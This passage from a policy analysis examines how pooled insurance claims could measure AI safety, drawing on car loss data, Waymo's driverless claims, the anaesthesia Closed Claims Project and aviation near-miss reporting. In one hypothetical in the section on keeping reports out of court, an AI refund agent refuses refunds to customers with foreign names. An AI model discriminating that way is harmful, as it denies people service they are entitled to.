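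The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) publishes losses for most car models under six kinds of cover, including damage to the insured car, injury to other people, and theft. It measures exposure in insured vehicle years, where one insured vehicle year is one car insured for one year. If insurers covered 200,000 cars of one model for a year and received 12,000 collision claims, the rate would be 6 claims per 100 insured vehicle years. A model with 20,000 cars and 1,800 claims would have fewer claims but a higher rate, 9 per 100.

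The pooling depends on every car's vehicle identification number, or VIN. Decoding it gives the make, model and year, and often some of the equipment, so claims from dozens of insurers can be combined for the same kind of car. In return, IIHS gives member insurers the industry-wide loss data and the software for decoding VINs. Members also reveal little that a rival could use against them, because a rival can learn from the pool that a model is expensive to insure, but not which of its owners drive well.

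Claims comparisons were part of the case for automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a car is about to hit something. HLDI found that cars with the system had fewer claims for damage to other people's property than similar cars without it. In 2016, 20 carmakers agreed with IIHS and the federal road safety regulator to make it standard on almost all new cars sold in the United States by September 2022. For its comparison, HLDI needed to know which cars had the system, how long each car was insured, and how many claims followed, but it did not need to reconstruct individual crashes.

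A car model's claims also depend on who buys it. Losses are high for large two-door cars under every kind of cover, and IIHS's *Auto insurance* notes that most of them are versions of the Dodge Challenger, which seems to attract aggressive drivers as well as thieves. Similarly, if cautious banks preferred one AI model and hurried start-ups another, the second would have the worse claims record even if the two were equally reliable.

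AI claims have nothing like a VIN. An identifier that recorded each deployment's model version, instructions, tools and permissions would let insurers sort their claims the way HLDI does, without asking adjusters to work out what caused each failure.

### Using claims to test driverless cars

The most direct use of claims data to measure an AI system's safety comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and the reinsurer Swiss Re. They counted third-party liability claims, in which other people seek payment for injury or damage, and compared Waymo's rate per million miles with that of human drivers in the same postal areas.

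Their first comparison covered 3.8 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody behind the wheel. The cars had no bodily injury claims and 0.78 property damage claims per million miles. Human drivers would have had 1.11 and 3.26, respectively.

Those rates are based on very few claims. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars had no injury claims and three property claims, while human drivers would have had about four injury claims and 12 property claims. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, there would still be a 1.5% chance of no injury claims. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property claims, but with a count that small, a standard 95% interval runs from a reduction of about 30% to about 95%. The two companies also found significantly fewer claims of both kinds over 35 million miles of test driving, though a trained specialist sat behind the wheel and could have prevented some of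 the crashes.

A follow-up covered 25.3 million driverless miles by Waymo's cars in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers and bodily injury claims were 92% lower, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Because Waymo's cars are newer than the average human driver's car, the follow-up also compared them with people driving recent cars with modern driver-assistance features. Against that group, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

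At the human rate from the first study, 25.3 million miles would produce about 28 injury claims, so a 92% reduction leaves about two. By the same rough method, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 74% to 99%, and even 74% would be a large improvement. But the result took 25.3 million miles to obtain, and Waymo updated its software during that time, so the result is an average across all those versions.

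Both companies had something to gain, because Waymo needs regulators and passengers to believe that its cars are safe, and Swiss Re could sell cover to driverless fleets. An independent check is possible because American regulators require companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) used those reports instead of claims, perhaps partly because HLDI's database excludes vehicles insured for commercial use.

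The researchers first had to make the reports comparable with human crashes. Companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, whereas around half of all human crashes go unreported. After removing duplicates and incidents that were not crashes, the researchers judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 to the police. Waymo's cars, driving without a human, were in 64 of these reportable crashes over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (Smart Cities Dive, a news site, gives both rates). The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

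These reductions are smaller than those in the claims study, and the two studies measure different things. IIHS counted every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever caused it. A driver who hits the back of a Waymo car is unlikely to claim against Waymo, so the crash would appear in the IIHS figures but probably not in the claims data.

According to Waymo's own crash data, over 170.7 million driverless miles through December 2025, its cars were in 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have been. For injury crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another, the reduction was only 44%. The data do not show which vehicle was in front. If the cars sometimes braked in ways that surprised the drivers behind them, liability claims would be poor evidence of the problem, because the driver who failed to stop is often held legally responsible.

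The same data showed 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 92% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The second figure compares about three crashes with the 38 expected of human drivers, so it is less precise than it looks. Waymo passed 200 million miles in February 2026.

Other companies' safety is harder to judge. IIHS found 50 crashes involving Cruise's cars and 10 involving Zoox's that people would normally report to the police, including crashes on test drives with a human on board. It could not calculate a crash rate for either company, because the regulator requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers it. Cruise's 50 crashes might be a better record than Waymo's 89, counted the same way, or a much worse one. An insurer could ask a fleet's operator for its mileage before setting a premium.

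### How General Motors lost drivers' trust

The drivers in Jin and Vasserman's study chose to share their data and knew it would affect their premiums, but many General Motors drivers did not, according to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency. In January 2025 it accused GM and its subsidiary OnStar of using a misleading sign-up process for a feature called Smart Driver, and of collecting precise locations and driving behaviour from millions of vehicles and selling the data without consent. Data brokers bought the data and resold it to insurers, which raised some drivers' premiums, as Engadget's *FTC finalizes GM punishment over driver data sharing scandal* recounts.

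The FTC called GM's conduct an "egregious betrayal of consumers' trust", and its final order bars GM for five years from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies, the firms that compile files on individuals for lenders and insurers. For 20 years, with a few exceptions, GM must also get drivers' express consent before collecting, using or sharing data from their cars. It must let drivers see and delete the data it holds for the same period.

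The order still allowed GM's customers to use telematics insurance. In its reply to public comments, the FTC explained that they could send driving data directly to their own insurers in exchange for a discount. The information might be much the same, but the driver would decide whether to send it.

Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver would need to gain $93, or about 12% of a year's premium, before agreeing to be monitored. The estimate covers privacy, the effort of driving more carefully and the bother of deciding. It comes from a programme whose customers knew what they were signing up for, and people who had found out from the news that their car was sending out data on their driving would presumably want more.

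### Telematics for AI agents

An AI insurer could use telemetry much as car insurers use telematics. Every action an AI agent takes passes through computers that can record it, so the insurer wouldn't need to send the customer a device. The table shows possible AI equivalents of the main telematics measurements.

| For a car | For an AI agent | Who can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | Tasks completed, such as refund requests decided | The deployer; the developer sees the calls to its model |
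| Night driving and high speed | The share of actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions | The deployer, and in part the developer |
| Harsh braking | Requests that a safeguard blocks | Whoever runs the safeguard |
| A passenger grabbing the wheel | Decisions that a person reverses | The deployer |

Much of the raw data exists. Developers already count tokens, since they charge by them, and many deployers keep logs of what their agents do. Using the data for insurance is mostly a proposal. Trout and colleagues recommend partnerships with developers, which would help insurers set premiums by how much AI a policyholder uses and later check that its safeguards stay in place. They treat this monitoring as a second stage. In the first, insurers would rely on rapid audits and base prices partly on agents' test scores. Trout's co-authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic,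 though according to their report this does not mean either company endorses the plan.

A developer could not supply everything in the table. If a clerk at the retailer cancels a refund in the payment system, the model's developer does not find out. The developer also may not know which calls belong to the same task. So the insurer would need the developer's data on calls and blocked requests and the deployer's data on tasks and reversals, and somebody would have to match the two.

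A developer would also need its customers' permission to sell their usage data to insurers. Selling it without asking would repeat GM's mistake, and the customers could leave more easily than somebody who has just bought a car. Some might move to a model they can run on their own computers, where the developer can't see their usage. Sharing counts of tasks and blocked requests would probably worry them less than sharing the text of their own customers' conversations, and the counts would be enough to calculate a failure rate.

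### Why a mile is a better unit than a token

An agent's failure rate per token can improve while the agent gets worse. Suppose a retailer's agent decides 1,000 refund requests, uses 500 tokens on each and makes 10 mistakes. That is 20 mistakes per million tokens. A new version reasons at greater length, using 5,000 tokens per request, and makes 20 mistakes on the same number of requests. Its rate is 4 mistakes per million tokens, an apparent improvement of 80%, although customers are twice as likely to get a wrong decision.

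Miles are a useful measure of a car's exposure to risk. A mile stays the same length when the car's software changes, and mileage bears some relation to danger because each extra mile brings more junctions and pedestrians. Tokens are a weaker measure for an AI agent, which might spend 10,000 tokens on a harmless poem and a few dozen on deleting a database. Miles also made it possible to compare Waymo with human drivers, because people drive miles too. Human staff don't use tokens, but they do decide refund requests, so a retailer could compare its agent with the clerks who previously handled them.

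Counting model calls is only a partial improvement on counting tokens. An agent might settle one refund in three calls and need 40 for the next because the order lookup keeps failing. The best unit is probably the completed task, as long as everyone agrees on when a task is complete.

Even crash rates per mile need adjusting for where the cars drive. Waymo estimates that on the kinds of road its cars used, human drivers would have had 7.47 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.98 in Phoenix. A fleet that moved half its cars from Phoenix to San Francisco would have more crashes per mile even if the cars drove as before. Waymo therefore adjusts the human figures to match the areas where its cars drive most. AI tasks vary more than city streets do, so an insurer would have to compare refund decisions only with other refund decisions, and perhaps separate $20 refunds from $2,000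 ones.

### Would the warning signs predict losses?

Harsh braking is useful to an insurer because drivers who do a lot of it later make more claims. Nobody has shown publicly that blocked requests or human reversals also predict claims. Many blocked requests might mean that the agent often tries to do things it shouldn't. They might also mean that the retailer's strict safeguards stop mistakes other retailers would let through, in which case the retailer could have fewer losses than average.

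An insurer could find out by copying Jin and Vasserman's test. It would record each policyholder's reversal rate for a few months, sort the policyholders into fifths by that rate, and count the claims each group made afterwards. Suppose 100 of its 2,000 policyholders each made one claim in the following year. If reversals predicted losses about as well as driving scores do, the best fifth might have 8 claims and the worst 28. The insurer could be fairly confident that those two groups differed but learn little about the groups in between. By the end of the year, many policyholders would also have changed their models. A car insurer has hundreds of times as many customers, and their driving habits change more slowly.

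Businesses could also improve some of these numbers without becoming safer. A driver who wants fewer harsh stops on the record generally has to leave more room or slow down earlier, but a retailer can reduce reversals by telling its clerks to check fewer refunds. In the motor study, the drop in claims showed that drivers had become safer. An AI insurer might wait a long time for such evidence, but it could find out sooner by planting known errors among the refunds. If clerks reverse half as many decisions as before but still catch nearly all the planted errors, the agent has probably improved.

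## When has research on pooled claims made an activity safer?

Car insurers pool counts of claims, which don't show how each crash happened, but American anaesthetists have read the claim files themselves. Since the mid-1980s, volunteers for the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) have searched insurers' records of patients who died or were injured under anaesthesia for recurring mistakes. Their Closed Claims Project is the nearest precedent for opening AI claim files to safety researchers.

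### How anaesthetists got access to the files

In the early 1980s, malpractice premiums for American doctors soared. Anaesthetists made up 3% of insured doctors but accounted for 11% of the money paid for patient injuries, according to *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* (Cheney, 1999), written by the project's director. In 1984 the society's president, Ellison Pierce, started several safety programmes, including the Closed Claims Project. The hope was that fewer injuries would mean fewer claims and lower premiums.

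The idea of using insurers' files came from a lawyer, who suggested it to a friend training in anaesthesia. *Closed Claims Study Seeks Data* (Ward, 1986) describes how two doctors tried it on a decade of files from one insurer, Aetna, in Washington State. The American Society of Anesthesiologists then approached the insurer St. Paul and several doctor-owned insurers. By 1999, 35 insurance organisations had given the project access to their files. The companies it had recruited insured about 14,500 of the roughly 23,000 anaesthetists practising in the United States.

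Insurers stood to gain from the research. In an early batch of 156 claims, reviewers estimated that newer monitors would have prevented 20% of the complications, and the preventable ones accounted for $13 million of the $24 million paid. Insurers could also ask for the project's data. The project used only closed claims, which had been dropped, settled or decided in court, so a reviewer's criticism could not affect the outcome.

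A typical file held the hospital and anaesthesia records, statements from staff, expert reviews, summaries of sworn testimony, and the amount paid. That is far more than the file on the retailer's refund agent would contain, partly because patients had filed lawsuits in 82% of the claims (Posner, 2001, *Closed Claims Project Shows Safety Evolution*).

Practising anaesthetists went to the insurers' offices and filled in a standard form for each claim. They recorded facts, such as the type of anaesthetic, and made judgements, such as whether the care was adequate and whether better monitoring would have prevented the injury. One of the project's investigators then checked these judgements. If the investigator disagreed with one, a second investigator looked at it, and if the disagreement remained, all three discussed the case.

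The database leaves out the location and the names of patients, doctors, hospitals and insurers. Nobody can match an entry to the original file. This protects everyone involved, but a researcher who later thinks of a new question cannot go back to the file for the answer.

### What the files revealed

Among the first 900 claims, reviewers found 14 in which a young, healthy patient's heart suddenly stopped during surgery under spinal anaesthesia. Six patients died and the others suffered permanent brain damage, although staff had managed the emergency appropriately. A single hospital might never have seen two such cases. After comparing all 14, the reviewers suspected that chest compressions send too little blood to the brain when a spinal anaesthetic has blocked the nerves that keep blood vessels tight. They recommended giving adrenaline earlier, and later reports from other doctors supported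 this.

Breathing problems were much more common. Caplan, Posner and colleagues (1990), in *Adverse respiratory events in anesthesia*, analysed 1,541 claims and found that 522 of them (34%) involved breathing. In 85% of those the patient died or suffered brain damage, and reviewers judged that better monitoring would have prevented 72%. Three mechanisms accounted for about three-quarters of the breathing claims:

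- In 196 claims the patient plainly got too little air, but the file did not show exactly why.
- In 94 claims the breathing tube went into the gullet instead of the windpipe.
- In 87 claims the anaesthetist had trouble getting the tube in. Reviewers thought better monitoring would have prevented only 36% of these injuries.

The cases in which the tube went into the gullet showed that a routine check can fail. An anaesthetist can listen to the patient's chest to confirm that the tube is in the windpipe, but this check gave the wrong result in 48% of the claims whose files recorded it.

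Two newer devices could catch the mistake. A pulse oximeter measures the oxygen in the blood, and a capnometer measures the carbon dioxide in exhaled breath and finds almost none if the tube is in the gullet. For *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (Tinker, Dull and colleagues, 1989), reviewers examined 1,175 claims from 17 insurers and judged whether extra monitors would have prevented the injury, even if the devices weren't available at the time. They thought monitors would have prevented 31.5% of the injuries, and that the two devices together could have prevented 93% of those. Payments for the injuries judged preventable were 11 times as high as for the rest.

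Reviewers of AI claims could ask a similar question, such as whether a daily cap on refunds would have limited the retailer's loss.

The society's standards committee considered the findings about breathing when it required pulse oximetry during surgery and in the recovery room, and carbon dioxide measurement to check the breathing tube's position. Cheney calls claims data the only substantial national evidence available at the time, but does not say the standards depended on the project. Insurers then helped the standards spread. APSF, a foundation for anaesthesia safety, reported that an Alabama insurer took 20% off the premiums of anaesthetists who agreed to use both devices and document their use. APSF's *CA Insurer Notes Fewer Claims, Lower Premiums* reported that a California insurer was adding the society's standards to its policies.

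The shares judged preventable are probably too high. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, wrote two versions of 21 anaesthesia cases, identical except that the patient recovered in one and suffered severe, lasting harm in the other. Experienced anaesthetists were about 30% more likely to call the care substandard when the harm was severe. Most of the breathing claims ended in death or brain damage, so the same bias may have inflated the 72%. The finding about listening to the chest is more reliable, because it relies on what doctors wrote down at the time.

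### Did the project make anaesthesia safer?

Trout and colleagues cite three figures to support the project's reputation. Deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 anaesthetics in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Over the same period, death and permanent brain damage fell from 56% of claims to 32%. Insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for anaesthetists who adopted the recommended practices.

The death rates are the least certain of these. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine reported that the rate had fallen from 2 in 10,000 in the 1980s to between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 300,000, which would be a 40- to 60-fold improvement instead of a tenfold one. Lagasse's *Anesthesia safety* (2002) reviewed death rates published between 1966 and 2000 and challenged the institute's account.

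Detailed records from one university hospital also suggest a higher rate. *Relationship between Malpractice Litigation and Human Errors* (Edbril and Lagasse, 1999) covers 37,924 anaesthetics given there between 1992 and 1994. The hospital's anaesthetists reviewed the bad outcomes together and attributed three deaths to errors by anaesthesia staff, or about 1 in 12,600 anaesthetics. If the true rate had been 1 in 100,000, the chance of three or more deaths would have been below 1%. The hospital may have treated unusually sick patients, and other studies may define an anaesthesia death differently. Still, one of the three patients died because nobody noticed that a breathing tube was in the gullet, the mistake the new monitors should catch.

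The fall from 56% to 32% in the share of claims for death or brain damage does not mean there were fewer such claims. The share would fall by the same amount if there were 56 among 100 claims in one decade and 56 among 175 in a later one. Cheney acknowledges that the project's data cannot show whether severe injuries became less common or claims for minor ones became more common.

Cheney thinks the fall in premiums implies that severe injuries did become rarer. *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) supports this. It reports that many insurers cut anaesthetists' premiums after paying out less on their claims, in some places on top of general reductions for doctors. But insurers gave discounts like Alabama's in return for a promise to use monitors, so those discounts reflect what the insurers expected to happen.

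The kinds of claims that declined are better evidence. Posner reports that breathing problems fell from 36% of claims in the 1970s to 14% in the 1990s, mostly because claims for undetected gullet intubation and inadequate ventilation almost vanished. Claims for difficult intubation, which the monitors do little to prevent, stayed relatively constant. If better drugs and training had caused most of the improvement, those claims would probably have become less common too.

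This is evidence for the monitors more than for the project, because hospitals began using both devices in the mid-1980s, before the project published its main findings about them. Pierce, in *Anesthesiologists’ Malpractice Premiums Declining*, gives standards and monitors much of the credit but also mentions better training, more qualified practitioners and better-organised departments, and concedes that "we may never know the precise reasons". Trout and colleagues write that the project and other efforts by mutual insurers are widely regarded as a major cause of the fall in deaths. One of the two sources they cite is a 2011 review by Metzner, Posner and colleagues, a team that included project staff.

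The project probably sped up the spread of the monitors, because it gave the society national evidence for requiring them. The project's data cannot show by how much. To measure that, someone would have had to compare similar hospitals that adopted the standards at different times.

### Causes without rates

The project has a rough count of the anaesthetists its insurers cover, but not of the anaesthetics they give. The 94 claims about tubes in the gullet therefore show that the mistake recurs, but not how often. Some researchers have found the number of anaesthetics elsewhere. *Anesthetic mishaps and the cost of monitoring* (Whitcher, Ream and colleagues, 1988) estimated from insurance data that insurers paid about 1.5 claims per 10,000 anaesthetics. That is a rate of paid claims, which can differ greatly from the rate of mistakes.

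At Edbril and Lagasse's hospital, 13 patients suffered disabling injuries because of errors by anaesthesia staff, and 18 cases led to a lawsuit or a letter threatening one. No case was in both groups. With only 13 injuries, the lack of overlap could partly be chance. As many as a fifth of such injuries might normally lead to legal action, but the other four fifths would still be absent from claims data.

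Cheney uses claims to generate hypotheses and leaves the testing to other studies. When the files did not show why some children's hearts had stopped under anaesthesia, the project helped set up a registry for these cases in 1994. The 63 participating institutions reported nearly 300 cardiac arrests in more than a million anaesthetics, a rate of 2.7 per 10,000. AI researchers could likewise find a recurring fault in claim files, then ask a few deployers to count how often it appears in their logs.

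Research on pooled AI claims would need to move faster than the anaesthetists' research did. An injury took about five years on average to reach the Closed Claims Project's database. The American Society of Anesthesiologists published guidelines on difficult intubation in 1993, and in 1999 Cheney was still several years away from having enough claims to judge whether they had helped. Caplan, Posner and colleagues suggested that investigators might have to start collecting data as soon as somebody recognises an incident.

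### Nuclear operators share incidents before anyone claims

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators realised how much of their own potential loss was uninsured. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, accredits operators and pools incident reports. INPO collects these reports instead of claims, so it doesn't have to wait for an insurer to pay for a loss.

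Insurance gives nuclear operators a reason to take part in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to join, according to Trout, and operators can earn premium discounts. INPO can also embarrass a utility that ignores its warnings. In one case it took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

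Serious incidents have declined sharply since then, but as with anaesthesia, it is hard to separate the effect of shared data from that of other changes, including regulation. Trout credits peer pressure, the constant threat of regulatory action, and the fragile public trust on which all the operators depended. An accident at one plant could turn the public against every other plant. By contrast, if one retailer's AI agent hands out improper refunds, rival retailers lose nothing, so they have little reason to inspect one another. The few leading AI developers are more like the nuclear operators, and Trout and colleagues suggest that developers could form their own mutual insurer for catastrophic risks.

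### Would it work for AI deployments?

The Closed Claims Project had several advantages, and few of them apply to AI deployments as a whole.

| What helped in anaesthesia | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|
| Members of one profession could judge each other's work | Only within some trades, such as law |
| Hospitals carried out similar procedures | Not in general, though refund agents at different retailers may be similar enough |
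| A professional society ran the project, paid for it and had the insurers' trust | No obvious host exists yet |
| A few dozen insurers covered most of the profession | Few insurers cover AI by name, but silent cover spreads claims across many more |
| Files contained detailed records made at the time | Rarely, unless the deployer kept its logs |
| Patients' bodies stayed the same | No, since models can change within months |

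A project that began with one trade would avoid some of these problems. Lawyers are a promising choice because they have professional bodies that could host the project. Other lawyers could judge whether somebody should have caught an invented citation, and what check would have caught it.

A similar review of AI claims could start with about 100 files. Among the first 432 claims that Ward's colleagues reviewed, 29 (about 7%) involved a breathing tube that had gone into the gullet without anyone noticing. If one cause were equally common among AI claims, 100 files would contain about seven examples, enough for a reviewer to notice a pattern.

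AI claims would be harder to anonymise than anaesthesia claims. The anaesthetists could delete the names of hospitals and insurers without losing much medical information. If an AI project deleted the name and version of the model, its researchers could not tell whether similar failures came from one model or several.

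## How could claims data be shared without discouraging reports?

Anaesthetists could seldom keep a bad outcome from their insurers, because in most of the claims that researchers read, the patient had already sued. But a retailer whose AI agent has paid improper refunds can often avoid telling its insurer. If it expects outsiders to read its claim file, it may decide that the insurance payment isn't worth claiming, and researchers would then get no data on the failure.

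### When reporting pays

A policyholder gains financially by reporting a loss if the insurer's payment exceeds the later rise in premiums plus the expected cost of disclosure. That expected cost is the increase in the chance of a lawsuit caused by reporting, multiplied by what the lawsuit would cost the policyholder after any insurance.

Suppose a retailer reports an AI failure to its insurer, which would pay it $50,000 and then raise its premiums by a total of $20,000. The report might also reach a customer's lawyer, creating a 5% risk of an uninsured $1 million lawsuit. That risk costs $50,000 on average, so the retailer would lose an average of $20,000 by reporting and would stay silent. If new rules cut the risk to 1%, its average cost would drop to $10,000 and the retailer would gain an average of $20,000 by reporting. It would break even at a 3% risk.

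The same 5% risk would hardly matter to a retailer expecting $1.9 million. A poorly designed sharing scheme would therefore discourage mainly small claims, and researchers could mistake the drop in claims for an improvement in AI.

Near-miss reports are harder to collect, because the insurer pays nothing for near misses. Suppose a clerk stops an AI agent from paying a fraudulent invoice. Reporting this takes $500 of staff time and adds a 0.5% risk that the report is used in a later $1 million lawsuit as evidence that the company knew about the fault. Reporting would therefore cost the company $5,500 on average. An insurer could offer a $6,000 credit on the next premium, although policyholders might then report trivial events to collect it.

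### What drivers don't report

Car insurers have long known that customers make this calculation. In many countries a driver's premium depends on past claims, under a scale of discounts and surcharges called bonus-malus. If a driver scrapes a gatepost, the insurer might pay €500 towards the repair but charge €200 a year more for three years, so the driver would save €100 by not claiming. Actuaries call this reluctance to claim "bonus hunger" and allow for it when they estimate accident rates from claims. If an insurer increased its surcharges, it would record fewer small claims even if its customers drove as before.

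Nobody knows exactly how many claims go unfiled, since insurers never hear of them. Police records don't provide the number, because they leave out about half of all crashes and don't show which drivers told their insurers.

Some American car insurers promise not to raise the premium after a first accident, which they call accident forgiveness. An AI insurer could make the same promise for small failures. In the retailer's case, cancelling the $20,000 rise would make reporting just break even at the 5% risk.

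Standard American general liability policies require policyholders to give the insurer prompt notice of any event that may lead to a claim, as well as of claims themselves. But the usual penalty for not reporting an event is losing cover for it, which doesn't worry a business that never meant to claim.

The penalty matters more if a small loss might grow. Suppose there is a 2% chance that another customer sues over the same failure for $1 million. The retailer's policy would normally cover that suit, but the insurer refuses to pay because it was told of the failure too late. Not reporting would then cost the retailer $20,000 on average, the same as reporting. In practice the threat is weaker, because in most American states an insurer must show that the delay harmed it before it can refuse to pay under an ordinary liability policy.

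### What pilots get for reporting

Aviation has found a way to collect reports of near misses without paying for them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

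The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, agreed to pay for such a system but asked NASA to run it. The FAA recognised that people would not trust a programme run by the agency that could punish them, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* by AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

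A pilot, controller or mechanic who makes a mistake can send NASA a report, and an analyst removes anything that could identify them. The FAA generally waives the fine or licence suspension if the sender reports within ten days, the mistake was unintentional and the sender has had a clean record for the previous five years. The FAA also may not use the report itself as a basis for punishment. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes. In effect, the FAA gives up punishing some harmless mistakes so that people will report them.

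People have sent NASA more than 2.3 million reports, and it now usually receives over 10,000 a month. It has issued more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that could fix a problem, about one for every 280 reports. NASA says the reports contributed to several safety changes, including a 1981 rule against distracting activity in the cockpit at critical moments, but it accepts that nobody can know how many accidents they prevented.

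NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, the public collection of anonymised reports, warns that the agency does not verify them. The number of reports is also a poor measure of safety. In a similar programme, the Air Charter Safety Foundation received 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June. The foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that winter weather, holiday traffic and better compliance with the rules could explain the fall, but so could people reporting fewer of the problems they saw.

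A more serious difficulty for AI is that the aviation scheme's reports come from individuals, not businesses, as NASA told the federal budget office. A pilot fears losing a licence, and the FAA can remove that fear. A retailer whose AI agent overpaid refunds usually has no regulator to fear, but it worries about customers, rivals and lawyers. Waiving government penalties would therefore not change its 5% risk of a lawsuit. The aviation scheme does not stop an injured passenger from suing an airline and demanding its maintenance records.

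An engineer at the retailer is in a position more like the pilot's. Trout and colleagues want individual employees at AI developers to be able to report too. These employees would mainly need protection from their employers.

### Keeping reports out of court

American hospitals have the protection from lawsuits that aviation's scheme lacks. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analysis of a mistake to a patient safety organisation, a body the federal government has approved for this purpose. With narrow exceptions, courts cannot order anyone to hand over that analysis, and a patient's lawyers cannot use it as evidence. The lawyers can still obtain the patient's medical record and anything the hospital collected for another reason.

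Hospitals and patients have fought for years over where that boundary lies. Many states require hospitals to write incident reports, and some hospitals argued that they could make these reports confidential by sending them to a patient safety organisation. Kentucky's supreme court ruled against the hospitals in 2014, and Florida's did the same in 2017.

A similar law for AI could protect the engineer's explanation of why the agent approved the refunds, while still letting anyone who sued demand the logs, the agent's instructions and the payment records. This could cut the retailer's risk from 5% to 1% if the most damaging evidence is the engineer's admission that the team ignored a warning. The law would help less if the logs show the agent refusing refunds to customers with foreign names, because a lawyer could make the case without the explanation. It would at least weaken the motive that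 led lawyers in cyber cases to stop investigators from writing reports.

Companies would also have to believe that the protection will last. Trout and colleagues note that Congress has repeatedly let the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act lapse, which has created uncertainty for the groups companies use to share information about attacks.

### Six ways to share

The table applies the retailer's calculation to six designs. Under each design, courts would have the same access to the policyholder's own records as they do now.

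| Design | What researchers would get | What else a court could demand | Likely effect on reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate statistics | Numbers and costs of claims by type | Very little | Almost none |
| Anonymised files, released after closure | Accounts of causes, often years old | Nothing, since the copies are public | Small, if nobody can identify the policyholder |
| Full files in a secure research room | Causes, with model versions | The room's copies, unless a law protects them | Small, if policyholders trust the room |
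| Neutral host for reports | Near misses and small failures | Whatever the host has kept | Depends on the protection it can offer |
| Forensic reports before large settlements | Detailed causes of the biggest losses | The report, unless privilege covers it | Could deter mid-sized claims |
| Compulsory reports to a regulator | Incidents above a threshold | The report, unless a law protects it | Replaces the choice with the threat of a fine |

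Aggregate statistics are safe to publish as long as each number covers enough companies. If a table shows a single $8 million claim from a hospital in Vermont, people who work in Vermont's hospitals will know whose it was. Statistical offices avoid this by withholding very small counts. But researchers could not tell from the totals why the systems failed.

A claim file can explain what caused a failure, but sharing it after the claim closes could still lead to more claims. Suppose a bank's AI agent wrongly rejected 5,000 loan applicants, and one of them sued and settled. The file on that claim could help the other 4,999 sue. To prevent this, the insurer would have to withhold the file until the deadline for those lawsuits had passed, which often takes two years or more, and by then the bank would probably have replaced the model.

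In a secure room, researchers can study recent files without taking copies away. The US Census Bureau lets approved researchers analyse confidential business records this way, and its staff check the results before researchers can take them out. A researcher working on AI claims could see which model each file involved, but publish only a summary finding, such as that one version accounted for nine of 14 similar failures. Federal law protects census responses from the courts, but files in a room run by insurers would have no such protection, and a claimant's lawyer who learned of the room might demand them.

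A neutral host can protect reporters by keeping as little information about them as possible. Once NASA has removed a pilot's name from a safety report, it cannot give that name to a court. It also cannot ask the pilot further questions, so its analysts may call before they delete the identifying details. A host for AI reports could use a similar call to ask how many conversations the agent had handled, a measure of exposure that claim files usually lack.

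Requiring a forensic report would deter few of the largest claims. Suppose the report adds a 10% risk of an uninsured $5 million lawsuit, an average cost of $500,000. A retailer expecting a $1.9 million payout would still claim, but one expecting $300,000 would not, so the requirement should apply only to very large losses. Trout and colleagues also address the recommendation to reinsurers. If reinsurers imposed the condition on many insurers at once, customers would find it harder to avoid the requirement by switching insurers.

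Compulsory reporting works only if the regulator has a realistic chance of catching companies that stay silent. The retailer in the first example would lose $20,000 by reporting. If a regulator discovered one in ten unreported failures, a fine of just over $200,000 would make reporting worthwhile. If it discovered one in a hundred, the fine would have to exceed $2 million, which is hard to justify for a $50,000 loss. Compulsory reporting therefore suits deaths and large outages, which are hard to hide, better than mistakes that outsiders are unlikely to notice.

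A reporting duty can also make disclosure more expensive by exposing companies to lawsuits, as happened after states passed laws on reporting data breaches. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites a 2015 Ponemon Institute study that put a breached company's average legal costs at $1.07 million, compared with $170,000 for notifying people. CIRCIA, the 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks, is meant to avoid this problem by preventing claimants from obtaining the report a company files or documents created only to prepare it, though they can still demand the company's other records.

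### Do the proposals agree?

The insurance industry, its academic critics, a Brussels think tank and the Illinois legislature all want more incident reports. CSIS writes that they have converged on the same recommendation, but they disagree about who should report, who should read the reports, and whether reporting should be compulsory.

CSIS proposes a two-track database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards. (Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private auditors for AI, funded the CSIS report.) Companies would report routine incidents voluntarily, in return for confidentiality and a "safe harbor" like the one pilots have. CSIS says this voluntary track needs no new law. For severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure, Congress would require reporting and could protect those reports from courts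 and from freedom-of-information requests.

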